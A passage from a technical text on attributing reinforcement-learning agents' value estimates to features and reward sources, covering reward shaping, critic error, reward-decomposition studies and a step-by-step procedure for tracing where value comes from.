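Prediction attributions do change. If the critic learns the shaped values as accurately as the original ones, its output becomes $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, and by linearity

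$$\phi_i[V'] = \phi_i[V] - \phi_i[\Phi].$$

Potential-based reward shaping subtracts the potential's attributions from the prediction attributions. If the potential equals the original value function, an accurate critic returns zero in every state, so all the prediction attributions are zero.

In the version of the key world with two actions, let $\Phi$ be zero for every state without the key. The table shows the attributions under marginal removal for different potentials in the state with the key:

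| Potential with the key | Critic's output with the key | Key's prediction attribution | Key's outcome attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | −10 | −5 | 3 |

In every row, the agent opens the chest in the same situations, and opening it with the key is worth 6 points more than leaving. Yet the key's prediction attribution can be positive, zero or negative. A designer could make an accurate critic return any function $f(s)$ in the non-terminal states by setting the potential to $\Phi(s) = v^\pi(s) - f(s)$.

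Shaping has this effect because it rewards the agent for reaching a good state, which leaves less reward to collect from that state onward. The prediction attributions correctly describe future rewards under the new reward function, but a user who wants to know about the original task would misread them.

An analyst who knows the potential can correct for the shaping by adding $\Phi(s)$ back to the critic's output before calculating the attributions. The analyst can also treat the shaping as a separate reward source, whose component value is exactly $-\Phi(s)$. With a potential of 10, the value of zero would then be the sum of 4 from the key, 6 from the chest and −10 from the shaping.

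Many hand-made guiding rewards don't meet the conditions. If a designer leaves out the discount factor and gives a reward of $\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)$ while the agent discounts its return, the potentials no longer cancel. The total guiding reward then depends on which states the agent visits later, so both the outcome attributions and the best policy may change. A non-zero potential in a terminal state can have the same effect, because it changes how much the agent gains by ending the episode there.

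### Separating critic error

A critic may also predict reward that the agent will never receive. Write the critic's output as $V(s) = v^\pi(s) + e(s)$, where $e(s)$ is its error. Linearity then separates the attributions into a part for each source and a part for the error:

$$\phi_i[V] = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_i[v_k^\pi] + \phi_i[e]$$

Suppose the critic returns 14 instead of 10 for a state with the key and correctly returns 0 for one without it. Under marginal removal, the key's prediction attribution is now 7. The reward for holding the key contributes 2 of this, the chest contributes 3 and the critic's error contributes 2. A user who divided all 7 among the reward sources would therefore credit some of them with rewards that don't exist.

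The analyst can measure the critic's error in a state without labels by restarting the simulator there and comparing the average return with the critic's output. Under conditional removal, the analyst can also calculate one set of attributions from the critic's outputs and another from the recorded returns. The difference between the two sets estimates the attributions of the error, but it also includes noise from the returns, so the analyst needs enough visits to distinguish the error from the noise.

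With component critics, an analyst can find out which rewards the predictions are wrong about, but only by testing each critic separately. For example, if one critic predicts 5 points too many for the chest and another predicts 5 too few for the key, the errors cancel in the sum. Comparing that sum with the total return would not reveal that 5 points are credited to the wrong reward.

Yau and colleagues show a mistaken expectation of this kind in blackjack. They trained one agent on a small, fixed set of stored experience. Its belief map showed that it overestimated how likely it was to go bust if it took another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Forward simulation from the same state would show what really happens next, but not what the agent had learned to expect.

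### Reward sources as players

With the policy fixed, the game is additive when its players are the reward sources instead of the state features, so each source's Shapley value is its weighted component value. The empty set of sources has value zero, so these Shapley values sum to the whole value, not just its difference from the average.

The game is no longer additive if a new agent trains on each set of sources. For example, an agent might have to choose between a chest that gives a reward of 6 and a gem that gives a reward of 5. An agent trained on the chest alone gets 6, one trained on the gem alone gets 5, and one trained on both chooses the chest and gets 6. The chest's marginal contribution is 6 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The gem's Shapley value is 2.5.

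But the agent trained on both rewards never collects the gem, so its value comes entirely from the chest. The Shapley values of 3.5 and 2.5 don't describe where this agent's value comes from, though they may help a designer who wants to know how much each reward adds to what agents could earn.

### Reward bars with saliency maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues combined information about features and rewards in a way that resembles the split by source. At each turn, their agent had to attack an object in one of four areas of a map. It learned a separate Q-function for each of six reward types, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one. The screen showed these values as bars for each possible action.

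Each bar came with five saliency maps. To make them, the researchers changed one property of an object, such as its health or size, and measured how much the bar's value moved. The maps showed viewers which parts of the game affected each expected reward. The effects on a map don't add up to the bar's value, because each one comes from changing a single property while leaving the rest alone. Shapley values for each bar would add up to its difference from the average.

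When the study's four groups are pooled, people who saw bars, with or without maps, described the agent significantly better than those who didn't. The difference for maps was weaker (p = 0.086), so the evidence for showing expected rewards is somewhat stronger than for showing features.

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent's estimates that a single Q-value would have hidden in its total. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore, and its learning method had included these attacks in the values. The predicted penalties remained after training, when the agent no longer explored. Only eight people pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars.

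The flaw shows why it matters which policy a component critic describes. The bars showed the rewards the agent had learned to expect while exploring, not those it would collect afterwards. An analyst who wants to know which rewards the finished agent's value comes from should retrain the component critics without exploration or use simulation.

More information did not always help people predict the agent's next move. In three of the 14 decisions, those who saw both bars and maps had the lowest accuracy and those who saw neither had the highest. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In another decision, everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly, because the agent's attention to its own health was the important factor.

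A full table of attributions by feature and source could easily overwhelm a reader in the same way, since eight features and seven sources give 56 numbers for every state. It probably makes sense to show the component values first and then split by feature only the one or two that differ most from their averages.

### Features and rewards explained separately

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *TalkToAgent*, a system that uses language models to answer questions about a trained agent. They tested it on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at target levels. The reward has a penalty for each tank's distance from its target and a smaller penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps.

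For questions about features, the system uses DeepSHAP to explain the agent's actions. In the paper's example, the first pump responded mainly to the error in the second tank, and the second pump to the error in the first. For questions about expected rewards, a language model rewrites the reward code so it returns each penalty separately. The system then simulates the future and shows how much each penalty contributes to the Q-value and when. The agent first concentrated on reducing the penalty for the second tank and later reduced both.

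The two results are consistent, since the first pump responds to the second tank's error and that tank's penalty falls first. But the system never calculates how much of the reduction depends on the agent seeing that error. An outcome attribution split by reward source would measure this. The analyst would hide the error from the agent in the state being explained, simulate the future and record the change in each penalty.

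The simulation approach doesn't require retraining the agent, but it does require a simulator and access to the reward code. It measures the return the agent obtains, not the return its critic expects. Since a language model writes the new reward code, an analyst should check that the separate penalties add up to the original reward at every step. Kim and colleagues report that their system chose the right kind of explanation for about 97% of questions, but that figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

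### Credit for actions

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values for a different purpose, which is to help an agent learn which of its actions mattered. The players are the actions in one recorded episode. The worth of a set of actions is the episode's original return minus the return in a simulation where those actions are replaced with ones from a baseline policy.

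In one of their examples, the agent also has to pick up a key, then unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps in total. Picking up the key earns no immediate reward, but it receives about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later. This credit reflects the later events that the key makes possible.

This bears only indirectly on which reward a value comes from. Picking up the key receives credit, but that doesn't mean the key itself gives a reward. The credits also depend on the baseline agent. With a baseline that acts at random, nearly all the steps receive similar credit, but with one that walks towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door receive almost none, because that agent would have taken them anyway.

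The method could still help identify which action led to which reward. The difference between two returns is a sum over reward sources, so each action's credit splits by source just as a feature's attribution does. Potential-based shaping would not affect these credits under the conditions given earlier, because the original and simulated episodes start in the same state and their returns shift by the same amount. Li and colleagues did not test either of these derivations.

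### A procedure for finding the provenance

An analyst can start with the provenance itself and calculate attributions only if there is a further question about features:

1. List the reward sources, including any shaping, and change the reward code so that it returns each payment separately.
2. Check that the weighted payments add up to the original reward at every step.
3. Restart the simulator in the state of interest, run the fixed policy many times and average the discounted payments from each source. The same episodes serve for all sources.
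4. Add up the weighted averages and compare the total with the critic's output. A difference larger than the sampling error is critic error.
5. Choose any further calculation according to the question, using the table below.

If the simulator can't restart in a chosen state, component critics trained on labelled data can replace the averages in step 3. Their estimates will be less reliable in states the agent rarely visits.

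| Question | Quantity to calculate | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the value comes from each source? | Weighted component values | Labelled rewards, with restarts or component critics |
| Through which rewards does a feature raise or lower the estimate? | Prediction attributions for each source | Component critics; for conditional removal, labelled returns after matching visits may be enough |
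| Which rewards does the agent collect because it sees a feature? | Outcome attributions for each source | Labelled returns when the agent acts on partial information; if it can't return to the state, component Q-functions and behaviour attributions |
| Which rewards would change if the feature itself changed? | Difference in component values between two starting states | Labelled returns from simulations of both states |
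| How much of the estimate has no reward behind it? | Critic's output minus the average return | Unlabelled returns from the state |
| Which events does the agent expect to bring the reward? | Belief map multiplied by each source's rewards | A belief map recorded during training and a list of rewards by source |
| Which past action led to which reward? | Credits for actions, split by source | A recorded episode, a baseline policy and labelled simulations |
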